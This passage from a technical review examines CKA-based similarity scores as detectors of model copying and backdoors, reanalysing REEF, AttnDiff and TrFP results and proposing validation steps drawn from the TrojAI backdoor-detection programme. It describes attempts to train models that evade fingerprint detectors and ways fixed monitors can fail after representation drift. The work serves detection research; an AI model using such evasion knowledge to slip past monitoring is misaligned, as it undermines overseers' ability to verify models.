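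Heavy retraining barely lowered the score. Six models that other developers had trained further, on between 5 million and 700 billion tokens (words or word fragments), scored between 0.9947 and 0.9985. The largest amount is about a third of Llama-2-7B's original training data. Six pruned versions, which developers had made smaller by removing whole parts of the network, scored between 0.9278 and 0.9991. A direct comparison of weights gave zero for all six pruned versions.

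The evidence on merged models, which combine several sources, is weaker. REEF's scores for FuseChat-7B against three of its sources are 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991. The same three numbers appear in the same order for three of the pruned models, so one set is probably a copying error. Another merged model, FuseLLM-7B, scored 0.67 and 0.62 against two of its three sources, and the researchers counted both as correct identifications. They set no threshold, but their results table puts scores below 0.5 in the lowest of three bands.

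They also varied the probe set. With five derived and five unrelated models, most scores settled after 200 to 300 items. The unrelated models' scores drifted down to below 0.2, as expected from the small-sample bias of ordinary CKA. On four other datasets the derived models still scored higher, but the gap shrank from about 0.8 on TruthfulQA to about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. If derived models also scored close to 1 on ToxiGen, unrelated ones scored about 0.5. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025), a study of a rival method, reports REEF scores as high as 0.678 between Llama-2-7B and unrelated models on sentences from film reviews. A threshold of 0.5 can therefore fail when only the texts change, even if the source model is still Llama-2-7B.

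A shared architecture alone did not produce a high score. OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber have Llama's architecture, but their developers trained them from scratch on other data, and both scored low against Llama-2-7B. *FNF* (2026) reports REEF scores of 0.37 and 0.42 for two models of this kind against the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

In a last experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to train a copy that would escape detection. They fine-tuned a small model, OPT-1.3B, with a penalty on its similarity to the original. The penalty did not lower the similarity when combined with ordinary training, and when used alone it left the model able to do little more than repeat the word "and". This is a mild test, because the penalty measured CKA between the models' final outputs, whereas a copier who knew about REEF would target the hidden layer it uses.

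### The threshold on seven families

Tang and colleagues built seven families around Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Each family contributed eight models: the base model, its Instruct version (trained further to follow instructions), and fine-tuned, merged, compressed and other variants. They compared each base and Instruct model with the other 55 models, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. They treated a score of 0.5 or more as a sign of copying.

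REEF flagged all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones as copied, so about one in eight of its alarms was correct. A detector that always answered "copied" would have had the same error rates.

| Method | What it compares | Mean, related | Mean, unrelated | Related pairs flagged | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | products of weights | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
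| REEF | activations at layer 18 | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | responses to chosen concepts | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | changes in attention | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | changes from layer to layer | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

The three methods that wrongly flagged unrelated models, REEF, CREF and AttnDiff, all compute a CKA score as their final step. The others use cosine similarity. Tang and colleagues propose TrFP themselves, so they had an interest in the outcome. PCS was tested on slightly fewer pairs because it cannot compare one type of compressed model.

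The 672 unrelated pairs come from only 21 pairings of seven families, so they are weaker evidence than 672 independent pairs would be. The Qwen team developed three of the families, so "unrelated" means only that neither model descends from the other. Still, all 672 pairs scored at least 0.5, so that threshold is unusable here, however dependent the pairs are on one another.

Models that process images as well as text may also be harder to identify. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods developed for language models identify them poorly, and gives REEF as one example of such methods.

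### Bias, architecture and training

REEF uses ordinary CKA on 200 inputs, so small-sample bias could inflate the scores. Tang and colleagues checked this on the 14 base and Instruct models, which form 7 related and 84 unrelated pairs. Debiasing lowered the mean score from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for related pairs.

An effective dimension of about 50 would account for both changes. At that dimension and with 200 inputs, the approximation for partly similar layers raises 0.646 to 0.72 and 0.801 to 0.84. Although the layers have thousands of neurons, the bias matches that of a much narrower layer and is far below the 0.976 that the same researchers obtained with random numbers. Most of the similarity between their unrelated models is therefore real.

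All seven families are Transformers, so their shared architecture might explain the similarity. To test this, the researchers compared the seven pretrained models with one another, then repeated the comparison after replacing every weight with a random number. The pretrained models' debiased scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. With random weights, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, and the average was 0.46.

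A debiased score of 0.46 is high for untrained networks, probably because both networks receive the same texts and even random weights preserve some information about which texts share words or have similar lengths. Davari and colleagues saw something similar in the early layers of untrained image networks. The score therefore reflects both the architecture and the probe texts, and a different set of texts might give a different baseline.

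Training raised the average by 0.23, so architecture and texts cannot account for all of the trained score. The untrained average doesn't show that they account for two thirds of it, because training replaces the random weights and may not preserve the similarity those weights produced. The two models in *FNF* with Llama's architecture but different training data scored 0.37 and 0.42, below the average for untrained networks here, although the settings may differ.

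The control also doesn't show which part of training matters. Developers train large language models on similar web data and the same basic task, predicting the next token. Tang and colleagues suggest that models converge on similar representations for such reasons. Separating the effects of data and architecture would require training models of one architecture on deliberately different data, and models of different architectures on the same data.

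### Why a higher threshold only partly helps

With means of 0.889 and 0.728, raising the threshold would remove many false alarms, but not all the errors. In the 14-model test, even after debiasing, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 0.674 with its own Instruct version. Any threshold low enough to flag the real relation also flags the false one. This is a hard case, because the two base models come from successive generations of one developer's work and may share much of their training data. But a company accused of copying might well have trained its model on much of the same data as the model it allegedly copied.

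Pruned copies limit the threshold from the other side. The pool of 56 models contained none, but Tang and colleagues tested six pruned copies of Llama-2-7B separately. These are the same models that REEF's developers had used:

| Pruned copy of Llama-2-7B | REEF score, Zhang and colleagues | REEF score, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, pruned only | 0.937 | 0.674 |
| 1.3B, then retrained | 0.968 | 0.573 |
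| 1.3B, then retrained and tuned on chats | 0.971 | 0.424 |
| 2.7B, pruned only | 0.928 | 0.631 |
| 2.7B, then retrained | 0.970 | 0.674 |
| 2.7B, then retrained and tuned on chats | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the newer results, a threshold of 0.7 would miss five of the six copies, even though unrelated pairs in the main test average above 0.7. The 100% detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 does not hold for pruned models, since one pruned copy scored 0.424.

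REEF's scores may still carry information. If the debiased scores of related and unrelated pairs were normally distributed around their means of 0.801 and 0.646, each with a standard deviation of 0.07, a random related pair would outscore a random unrelated one 94% of the time. A threshold midway between the means would misjudge about 13% of each group. Tang and colleagues give no AUROC for REEF, and a true negative rate of zero at a threshold of 0.5 is compatible with almost any AUROC.

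*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) reproduced REEF on 34 models, 22 of which have a documented parent among the candidates. REEF distinguished a model's parent from models of other families with an AUROC of 0.968. When it had to pick the parent from the whole list of candidates, it ranked the right one first in 15 of 22 cases and among the first three in 21. Most lists contained several close relatives, which are harder to distinguish from the parent than models of other families are.

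Two further studies found that REEF ranked related pairs above unrelated ones less reliably. On 29 pairs of models, *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.886 for REEF, with 80% of related pairs found at a false positive rate of 1%. That study shares an author with Tang and colleagues. The *SELF* study used 65 models from seven lineages and obtained an AUROC of 0.878, with 63% of related pairs found at the same false positive rate. All three studies propose rivals to REEF, so their authors had little reason to make it perform well, which makes its fairly good ranking more credible. REEF's ranking carries over to other families much better than its threshold does.

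### Two tests of AttnDiff

REEF's mean score for unrelated models rose from 0.22 in its developers' experiments to 0.73 in the later test. The increase was even larger for AttnDiff. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from REEF's, applies CKA to attention, which determines how much a Transformer uses each earlier token when it processes the current one. The team wrote 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as a statement that parallel lines never meet and one that they always meet. For each pair, they subtract one sentence's table of attention weights from the other's in every attention head and keep the three largest singular values of the difference, which summarise its size and shape. The values from all heads form one row per sentence pair, and CKA compares one model's 60 rows with the other's.

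In their test, 11 models derived from Llama-2-7B averaged 0.994 and eight unrelated models averaged 0.165. Tang and colleagues obtained a similar average for related models (0.988), but their average for unrelated models (0.751) was more than four times as high.

The eight unrelated models were a favourable sample, since none of them scored above 0.23. The AttnDiff paper reports a larger comparison of 36 derived and 33 unrelated models. A threshold of 0.25 detected every derived model with a precision of 0.818, which implies eight false alarms among the 33 unrelated models. The average score for unrelated models therefore depends on which ones a researcher includes.

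Their results for merged models suggest that unrelated models score much higher still. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and these angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between models A and C cannot exceed the sum of the angles between A and B and between B and C. The merged model FuseLLM-7B scored 0.9962 with Llama-2-7B, an angle of 5.0 degrees, and 0.7851 with MPT-7B, an angle of 38.3 degrees. The angle between Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B can then be at most 43.3 degrees, so their CKA must be at least 0.73. Yet the same paper lists 0.22 for that pair in its results for eight unrelated models. Unless the probe sentences changed between the two experiments, at least one of these numbers is wrong. The implied minimum of 0.73 is close to the later mean of 0.751.

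The same argument applies to REEF. Zhang and colleagues report that FuseLLM-7B scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA-2-7B and 0.6200 with MPT-7B. If all three comparisons used layer 18 and the same texts, Llama-2-7B must score at least 0.65 with OpenLLaMA-2-7B and at least 0.59 with MPT-7B. Llama-2-7B would therefore have scored about the same as FuseLLM-7B despite inheriting nothing from either model, yet Zhang and colleagues read FuseLLM-7B's two lower scores as evidence that it had inherited something from them. A threshold of 0.5 would have produced false alarms in 2024 on models of that generation.

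### Possible reasons for the higher scores

Newer models may nevertheless resemble one another more than older ones did. Most of the families in the later test appeared in 2024 or 2025, after developers had settled on similar data and training recipes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which would require running REEF with identical settings on both generations of models. Tang and colleagues report no scores between Llama-2-7B and models outside its family.

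Llama-2-7B may be unusual, since both low averages come from comparisons with it. If a few texts cause extreme activations at layer 18 of this model and its descendants, but not in other models, they would lower its REEF scores with most unrelated models while its scores with its descendants stayed high. Comparing other unrelated models with one another would show whether the low scores depend on Llama-2-7B. The REEF paper reports low similarity for one pair that does not include it, InternLM-7B and its successor InternLM2-7B. This counts against the explanation, but a single pair cannot rule it out.

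The effect of different prompts has been partly tested. For AttnDiff, shortening the sentences from about 30 words to 10 raised the mean for unrelated models from 0.165 to 0.342. Keeping one singular value instead of three raised it to 0.271, and using plain attention without the subtraction raised it to 0.373. These increases are large for a method with a fixed threshold, but none brings the mean close to 0.751. Tang and colleagues wrote their own 60 sentence pairs, and neither team has run the other's. For REEF, both teams used 200 items from TruthfulQA, so the dataset cannot explain the difference, although how they selected and formatted the items might.

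The pruned models provide the best evidence that unreported settings matter. Both teams nominally used the same source model, copies, dataset and layer number, but one pruned copy scored 0.971 in the first set of results and 0.424 in the second. Newer training data cannot explain this gap, because the models are the same. For the six fine-tuned copies, the two teams' scores agree to within about 0.005, so the difference in set-up seems to matter mainly for copies whose layers no longer match the original's.

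Even a fixed layer number is ambiguous, because layer 18 lies just past the middle of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers but well before the middle of Qwen2.5-14B's 48. AttnDiff describes its version of REEF as an average over all layers. At a threshold of 0.5, this version gave no false alarms on the paper's 33 unrelated models and found 28 of the 36 derived ones, the reverse of the later result. However, its scores for the six fine-tuned and six pruned copies of Llama-2-7B match the published layer-18 scores to four decimals, so AttnDiff appears to mix old figures with new ones. The new scores include 0.24 for a copy of Qwen2.5-7B after random pruning of only 5%, so a threshold of 0.5 would class that copy as unrelated.

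### Comparing changes between layers

Tang and colleagues propose to compare how activations change from layer to layer instead of comparing one layer at a time. Their method, TrFP, does not use CKA. For each probe text, it follows the last token through the network. If h₀ is the token's representation before the first layer and hₗ the one after l layers, TrFP records three numbers at each step:

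$$\rho_l=\frac{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert},\qquad \delta_l=\rho_l-\rho_{l-1},\qquad e_l=\lVert h_{l+1}-h_0\rVert$$

The first number is the size of the layer's change relative to its input, the second is the difference between that size and the previous layer's, and the third is the total distance from the start. Reordering the neurons leaves all three unchanged, because they depend only on lengths. TrFP subtracts each number's average over the probe texts at that layer, so only differences between texts count. It then rescales the three numbers to comparable sizes. To compare two models, it matches layers by relative depth, computes the cosine similarity of the three numbers for each text, and averages the results.

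TrFP made no errors on the 56 models at a threshold of 0.5. Its scores were all above 0.88 for the six pruned copies of Llama-2-7B and averaged 0.81 for a merged model and its three sources. The researchers also trained two models to evade the method. The similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on the attacker's own texts, but stayed above 0.5 on a private set of texts. The stronger versions of the attack also damaged the models' performance.

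Subtracting the average over texts is sensible because it removes a pattern that many Transformers may share. But the researchers seem to have compared different combinations of the three numbers on the same seven families that gave the perfect result, so that result does not show how TrFP would perform on a new family. They checked five probe datasets, but with only one source model. AttnDiff also separated related from unrelated models almost perfectly in its developers' tests, but it correctly identified fewer than a third of the unrelated pairs when another team chose the models and wrote the prompts.

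## Comparisons across many models: changing the layer, the data and the checkpoint

When a second team tested REEF and AttnDiff, the models, the prompts and perhaps some settings changed together, so it is hard to say what raised the scores. Studies that compare many existing models without building a detector help because they often change one thing at a time. Most do not report error rates for detecting faults, but they show how much the scores of models without faults vary when the data, architecture, layer or checkpoint changes.

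### The same models on different data

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether vision models that look similar on one set of images also look similar on another. They used 64 pretrained models and 23 datasets, from everyday photographs to satellite pictures and medical images. On each dataset, they computed linear CKA between all 2,016 pairs of models, using a layer near the end of each network. They then correlated the 2,016 scores from each dataset with those from every other dataset.

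The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on others. But the correlation does not measure the level of the scores. If three pairs of models score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on photographs, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on satellite pictures, the correlation is exactly 1, yet a threshold of 0.5 splits the pairs on photographs while they all fall below it on satellite pictures. The range of scores did vary between the real datasets, so the paper can find the ordering "largely consistent" and still conclude that similarities "rarely transfer".

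Pairs with a very high or very low average similarity scored about the same on every dataset, while scores for pairs in between varied a lot. The pattern remained after the researchers stretched the scale near 1, so the upper limit of CKA does not explain it. If a detection threshold lies in this middle range, changing the probe images is especially likely to change the result.

The training objective, or what a network is trained to do, affected how well similarities carried over the most. Architecture had little effect, and model size had somewhat more. The collection contained 30 supervised models, which learn from labels, 20 self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images, and 14 image-text models, which match images with text. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and those between supervised and image-text models carried over worst.

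Objective and training data are partly confounded in this collection, since only image-text models had trained on the very largest datasets. As a check, Ciernik and colleagues picked a ResNet-50 and a large vision Transformer for each of the three objectives and compared these six models with the rest. The pattern again varied with the objective in both architectures. They suggest that labels and captions tie a network's features to particular categories that fit other datasets badly. Another explanation they mention is that the layer they used in self-supervised models may lie further from the network's task.

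Some supervised models looked very similar on photographs of pets and much less similar on ImageNet. This matters for backdoor experiments, many of which use supervised classifiers. Scores on ImageNet also agreed comparatively poorly with those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images that detection studies often use. A threshold set on one of these collections may not suit another, even with the same models.

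The relationship between CKA and performance also depended on the images. On most datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers or pets, pairs of models with lower CKA tended to differ more in accuracy. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs had high accuracy but low CKA. A low score on a varied probe set is therefore poor evidence that something is wrong with either model.

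The study also measured how many images a stable score needs. On subsets of ImageNet with 1 to 40 images per class, linear CKA settled at about 10,000 images, ten for each of the thousand classes. A version with a narrow radial basis function (RBF) kernel needed 30,000, and even then its scores varied slightly more between random subsets. This kernel replaces the dot product with

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

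which is close to 0 unless the two inputs lie near each other on the scale set by σ. With a small σ, only near neighbours count. Few pairs of images are near neighbours, so the score rests on a small part of the Gram matrix.

Both numbers are far above the 200 texts that REEF uses. But they apply to a very varied collection, and a narrower one may need fewer images. If the researchers used ordinary CKA, some of the early movement was probably small-sample bias.

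### Different architectures with similar training

The best evidence that a CKA score can stay steady across architectures comes from Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*. He compared 14 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Twelve, mostly image classifiers, included both convolutional and Transformer designs. The other two had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. He used 13,394 photographs in ten classes as the probe set and applied the null calibration of Gröger and colleagues.

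The twelve encoders had an average calibrated CKA of 0.865 with one another, while the two fill-in networks scored 0.116, a ratio of about 7.4. Calibration barely lowered the average, because chance scores are tiny with so many images. Radwan then removed one family at a time from the twelve, first the ResNets, then the ConvNeXts (a newer convolutional design) and then the standard vision Transformers. The ratio stayed between 7.3 and 7.5 each time.

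The two fill-in networks make only one pair, so the 0.116 is a single score, and removing families from the other group cannot change it. Only the average of the remaining encoders can change, and the reported range implies that it stayed between about 0.85 and 0.87. This stability means that no single family produces the high similarity, and that one could collect harmless encoders of several designs and expect a fairly stable average. It is much weaker evidence about fill-in networks in general, because another pair might score quite differently.

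The contrast also depends on the images. A network that separates ten classes will gather the photographs into ten clusters, so any two such networks will have similar Gram matrices. A network trained to fill in pixels is less likely to form those clusters. When Radwan repeated the comparison across other kinds of image, the ratio fell to 1.22. He concludes that the split between objectives is real but its size is specific to images that match ImageNet's classes.

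Other results in the paper show the same problem with absolute values. Calibrated CKA distinguished same-family pairs of encoders from unrelated pairs with an AUROC of 0.92, and with 0.916 on only 200 images. The median scores were 0.669 for same-family pairs and 0.547 for unrelated pairs, both well below the average of 0.865 among the twelve encoders of mixed design. The sets of models presumably differ, but a score of 0.67 would suggest a close relationship in one experiment and unusual dissimilarity in the other. The grouping was more robust. Family trees that Radwan built from seven probe sets agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.916.

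These results don't show that CKA can detect faults. The lowest scores belong to two sound networks with a different training objective, and a detector that treats low similarity as a warning would flag them. Radwan also checked whether encoders far from the shared arrangement perform worse. Across 12 encoders, the rank correlation between distance and error on CIFAR-100 was −0.20, which is not statistically significant. Without one outlier it was −0.56 (p = 0.07), meaning that more distant encoders tended to make fewer errors, the opposite of what a detector would need.

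His tampering tests come closer to detection. He altered an encoder's activations to imitate compression, pruning and further training, and the calibrated score against the original fell steadily as each alteration grew stronger. He also trained a classifier to recognise how a model had been modified, and it was right 88.9% of the time on architectures left out of its training. The traces of further training and of quantisation (storing numbers less precisely) carried over between architectures, but those of pruning did not. The result is encouraging because few CKA studies hold out whole architectures. But these are routine modifications, and a detector has to distinguish harmful modifications from harmless ones of the same kind. On eight models whose weights had actually been modified, the method identified the correct parent only four times.

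### Which layers correspond

In language models, the CKA score between two families can range from negligible to nearly perfect, depending on the set-up. One comparison covered six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, using nine evenly spaced layers of each and 10,000 texts. For four pairs from different families, debiased CKA averaged only 0.05 to 0.11 over all combinations of layers, and the best combinations reached 0.18 to 0.22. Shuffling the texts 500 times never produced scores as high, so the similarity is real but weak. For two Llama models of different sizes, the average was 0.61 and the best combination reached 0.91.

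That best combination is at the input, before either Llama model has processed anything. Both models use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and probably start from similar vectors for each token. Their final layers also score 0.89, perhaps because those layers prepare a prediction over the same list of tokens. Between models from different families, similarity rises towards the late layers, then drops sharply in the last few. A high score at the first or last layer may therefore reflect little more than a shared tokeniser. The two Llama models also share a design and a developer, so this pair cannot show how much each factor contributes.

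Radwan found far higher scores for six larger language models, five of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The median calibrated score was 0.907 and the lowest was 0.834, measured halfway through the networks on 5,000 sentences from film reviews. Tang and colleagues' debiased scores for unrelated models, 0.61 to 0.80, fall between Radwan's scores and those of the small models. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different texts, layers and methods of processing the activations.

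Radwan averaged the activations over all tokens of a sentence, which may have inflated the similarity scores. In many language models the first token has far larger activations than the rest, and averaging divides this large contribution by the length of the sentence. Two models could then score high mainly because both representations reflect sentence length. His finding that a single direction dominates the similarity between the language models fits this explanation but does not prove it. Repeating the comparison on sentences of equal length, or without the first token, would show whether it is correct.

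Anyone comparing networks of different depth also has to decide which layers to pair. The simplest rule is to use the same layer index in every network, as REEF does with layer 18, but that index is too high for a 12-layer network.

Pairing layers by relative depth seems more sensible, so that layer 18 of 32 corresponds to layer 27 of 48. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) provides some support for this, though it compares nearest neighbours instead of CKA scores. For one example text, depth mattered more than which model the layer came from. Layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B shared six of their ten nearest neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none.

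The correspondence is only approximate. Layer 30 of Llama's 32 and layer 40 of Gemma's 42 are both about 95% of the way through the model, but the paper also reports very similar neighbours for Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20, which are 31% and 48% of the way through. Matching layers by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13.

Matching layers by relative depth can fail in image networks too. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, in four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3, and ResNet-101 has 33, in stages of 3, 4, 23 and 3. Each new stage works on a coarser grid of image positions. A quarter of the way through, ResNet-50 has just entered its second stage, while ResNet-101 is already in its third, so the matched layers represent the image at different resolutions.

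Searching for the best match avoids any assumption about depth, but it raises the chance level, and more so in deeper networks. It can also make a detector miss a fault that changes one layer, because the search can move to a neighbouring layer that still matches, and the reported score hardly falls. In the Llama pair, the search would choose the input layers, where a change in later processing cannot show up. Searching on harmless models only, then keeping the chosen pair of layers for the suspect model, would avoid these misses, but the search has to be repeated for every new pair of architectures.

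### When the geometry stays and the coordinates move

Comparing two checkpoints of one network avoids the problem of matching layers, since layer 5 before training corresponds to layer 5 afterwards. But CKA can still miss an important change. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 tasks in a row, each with five new classes of photographs. After each task, they recorded the networks' activations on the same test images from the first task. In the main condition, replay, they mixed stored examples from earlier tasks with the new ones during training, and the networks kept their high accuracy on the first task.

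The activations for each image drifted steadily away from their original values, but CKA fell much less. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between consecutive checkpoints, and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. Si and Qin conclude that much of the drift roughly preserves the relations between images, as a rotation would.

CKA is designed to be unaffected by rotation, but rotation can break a classifier fitted to the old activations. Suppose a layer places images of cats at (1, 0) and images of dogs at (−1, 0), and a classifier answers "cat" whenever the first coordinate is positive. If further training rotates the representation by 180 degrees, cats lie at (−1, 0) and dogs at (1, 0). All distances and angles between images are the same, so CKA between the old and new representations is exactly 1, but the old classifier is now wrong about every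 image.

A linear classifier with weights w computes Xw from activations X. After a rotation R of the activations it computes XRw, which generally differs from Xw unless someone also rotates the weights back. The network's own later layers can adjust because they continue to train, but a separate monitor fitted to an earlier checkpoint stays fixed. Davari and colleagues' shifted class was the reverse case, with a low CKA score and a working classifier. Si and Qin did not test old classifiers on new activations, so it is unknown how much a monitor would suffer in practice. Running the old monitor on labelled examples from the new checkpoint would measure this directly.

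The first stage of the networks behaved differently. Its CKA was only about 0.64 even between consecutive checkpoints, and it varied widely between the ten networks trained in this condition. A threshold of 0.66 would therefore flag the first stage's average CKA after one harmless task, but would not flag any later stage's average even after 19 such tasks. When activations were compared directly, however, earlier stages changed more slowly than later ones. Perhaps the first stage responds to all images in much the same way. This shared response would keep similarity high in the direct comparison, but centring removes it, so CKA compares only the differences between images.

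High similarity between checkpoints can also be a bad sign. When a different method strongly penalised changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, the representations hardly changed, but the networks learned later tasks poorly. Si and Qin also added a drift penalty to the replay condition, and stronger penalties preserved accuracy on the first task but lowered it on new ones. A monitor that accepts any checkpoint with a high score would approve a network that has stopped learning.

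### Averaging over layers

Another way to avoid choosing a layer is to average over all of them. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLA-Trace* for vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They followed two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, from the original image-and-text model through general robot training to training on specific tasks. For each pair of checkpoints, they averaged CKA over matching layers, as Xia did for CLIP, but they did this separately for activations averaged over image tokens, text tokens and both together.

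During adaptation, the text representations changed most in π0.5, while in OpenVLA the changes were mainly in the image and combined representations. Someone monitoring only the text representations, with thresholds chosen using OpenVLA, might mistake π0.5's normal adaptation for a fault.

An average can also hide a large change in one layer. If all 32 layers of a model score 0.98 and one falls to 0.20, the average drops to 0.96. That layer may be crucial. Shi, Ren and colleagues blocked the connection through which π0.5 uses the image while generating actions. Blocking it only around the most vulnerable layer cut the model's success rate on a set of long tasks from 93.5% to 4%.

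The amount of drift in a representation did not show how much the model relied on it when choosing actions. In π0.5, the text representations changed most, yet blocking access to the text during action generation left success almost unchanged on three of the four sets of tasks. On the fourth, the long tasks, success fell to 39%. Blocking access to the image reduced success to 4% or less on all four sets.

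The researchers did not compare their scores with random features or shuffled inputs. They warn that the values depend on the dataset, the averaging over tokens and the choice of checkpoints, and they base their claims on relative patterns. Relative patterns are enough to describe how two models adapt, but setting an alarm threshold would require measuring how far the average falls during ordinary, successful training of the same model.

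## Validation needed before a CKA detector is used

Measuring how far CKA falls during ordinary training is one step in validating a detector. No published source sets out the whole sequence for CKA, so the plan below combines practices that researchers have used separately, mostly for detectors built on other signals. Its pass marks are judgements. The steps have to come in order, because adjusting a detector after seeing the test results turns the test models into development models.

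### The fault, the decision and the range of models

The claim that a CKA detector "detects backdoored models" is too vague to test. A testable version might cover image classifiers with 10 to 100 million parameters that a contractor trained from scratch on the customer's data. It might define the fault as a backdoor that changes the answer on at least 80% of triggered images, and specify that an engineer spends a day running further tests on any model that raises an alarm. Together, these details determine which models the test must include and how many errors are tolerable.

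The statement should include the strength of the fault, because a detector's performance can depend heavily on it. The best evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that ran competitions in backdoor detection for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a round on language models that admitted a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The four leading detectors all had an AUROC of 1.0 on the 12 test models. When the organisers then tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance. In another round, on question answering, much weaker backdoors lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05, so a builder can't assume either a large or a small drop in performance on weaker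 faults.

The difficult part of validating a provenance detector is deciding what counts as a copy. Tang and colleagues counted distilled models as members of their family. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven methods of tracing a model's ancestry, counted distilled students as unrelated to their teachers. The term "distilled" also covers different cases. DeepSeek's R1 distillations, for example, started from the weights of Qwen and Llama models and were trained on text generated by R1, so they inherited weights from one model and behaviour from another. Whether a detector should flag such models is a legal or contractual question, and someone has to answer it before anyone can count the detector's errors.

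### Fixing the detector on development models

The builder next uses only development models to fix the layer rule, probe set, preprocessing, estimator and threshold. *TokenPrint* (2026), a study of language model provenance, gives each model one role. Models that set its statistics never serve as controls, and quantised models never enter the calibration. It also groups models by ancestry instead of developer, which turns nine developer families into 11 groups. Otherwise, a Qwen model could help set a threshold while a DeepSeek model with Qwen weights served as supposedly new test data.

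The rule for choosing a layer should be usable on a new network without knowing whether that network is faulty. Choosing the layer that best separates clean from backdoored models does not meet this requirement, because it takes backdoored models of the new architecture. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses a better rule. It adds directions associated with traits such as honesty to a model's activations at several layers, and chooses a layer where this changes the generated text strongly while keeping it coherent. This requires only the original model, before any suspect training. A CKA detector could use a similar rule, or a fixed relative depth, provided that the rule is chosen in advance.

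Preprocessing needs to be specified just as precisely. When Zeng and colleagues reproduced REEF, they centred each neuron's activations and also divided them by their standard deviation, which is not part of the usual formula for linear CKA. This gives every neuron equal variance and so changes which directions dominate the score. They checked their code by comparing Qwen2.5-7B with its Instruct version, and the score of 0.816 matched a reference value to 15 decimal places. Every CKA detector should come with a few such reference pairs, since a small difference in software or text formatting could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between models. The detector should also use a debiased estimator, with null calibration if its decision rule searches over layers.

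Someone other than the detector's developer should hold the test models. Over the TrojAI programme, the organisers made 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They published one set for training and kept two more, called test and holdout, on government servers, where teams could submit detectors but not see the models. In one image classification round, a team's second to fourth submissions did very well on the public models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the public models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests that the earlier versions had partly memorised the public set. Among the teams whose submissions the organisers plotted, results were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not fitted their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions.

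A small laboratory can copy this by giving a colleague the finished code and threshold to run once. If the builder chose the layer by trying many, the final test should also use new probe inputs. Kaplan (2026) took a similar precaution with behavioural questions in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A preliminary run showed the clearest change in two of seven areas, so he wrote new questions for those two and based the published results on them.

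### Harmless changes and known faults

Before testing any held-out models, the builder measures how much the score moves when nothing is wrong. Six controls cover most causes:

| Control | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New sample of probe inputs | both models | noise from the choice of inputs |
| New training seed | architecture, data and recipe | spread between independently trained models |
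| Ordinary fine-tuning | starting weights | change from harmless use |
| Quantisation | the model, apart from numerical precision | change from compression |
| Shuffled inputs | both models and all the inputs | chance level |
| Random weights | architecture and inputs | similarity without any learning |

The first control is to score a fixed pair of different networks on several random samples of inputs. This adapts what Kaplan calls a null test, in which he compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model. The networks must differ because CKA is always 1 when a network is compared with itself on the same inputs. If the scores range from 0.78 to 0.84, the same pair would fall above a threshold of 0.80 on some samples and below it on others.

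The choice of harmless controls depends on the fault the detector is meant to find. A quantised copy of a clean model is a harmless control for a backdoor detector, but a provenance detector should flag it because it is still a copy. Harmless controls for a provenance detector are models that different teams trained separately on similar data.

The clean test models should also include mediocre ones. TrojAI's organisers kept their models as accurate as they could, because detectors tended to mistake ordinary classification errors for backdoors. That was sensible for a competition about backdoors, but a false positive rate measured on such models may understate the rate on models people buy. Even good clean models had natural weaknesses that behaved like triggers, and these caused false alarms throughout the programme.

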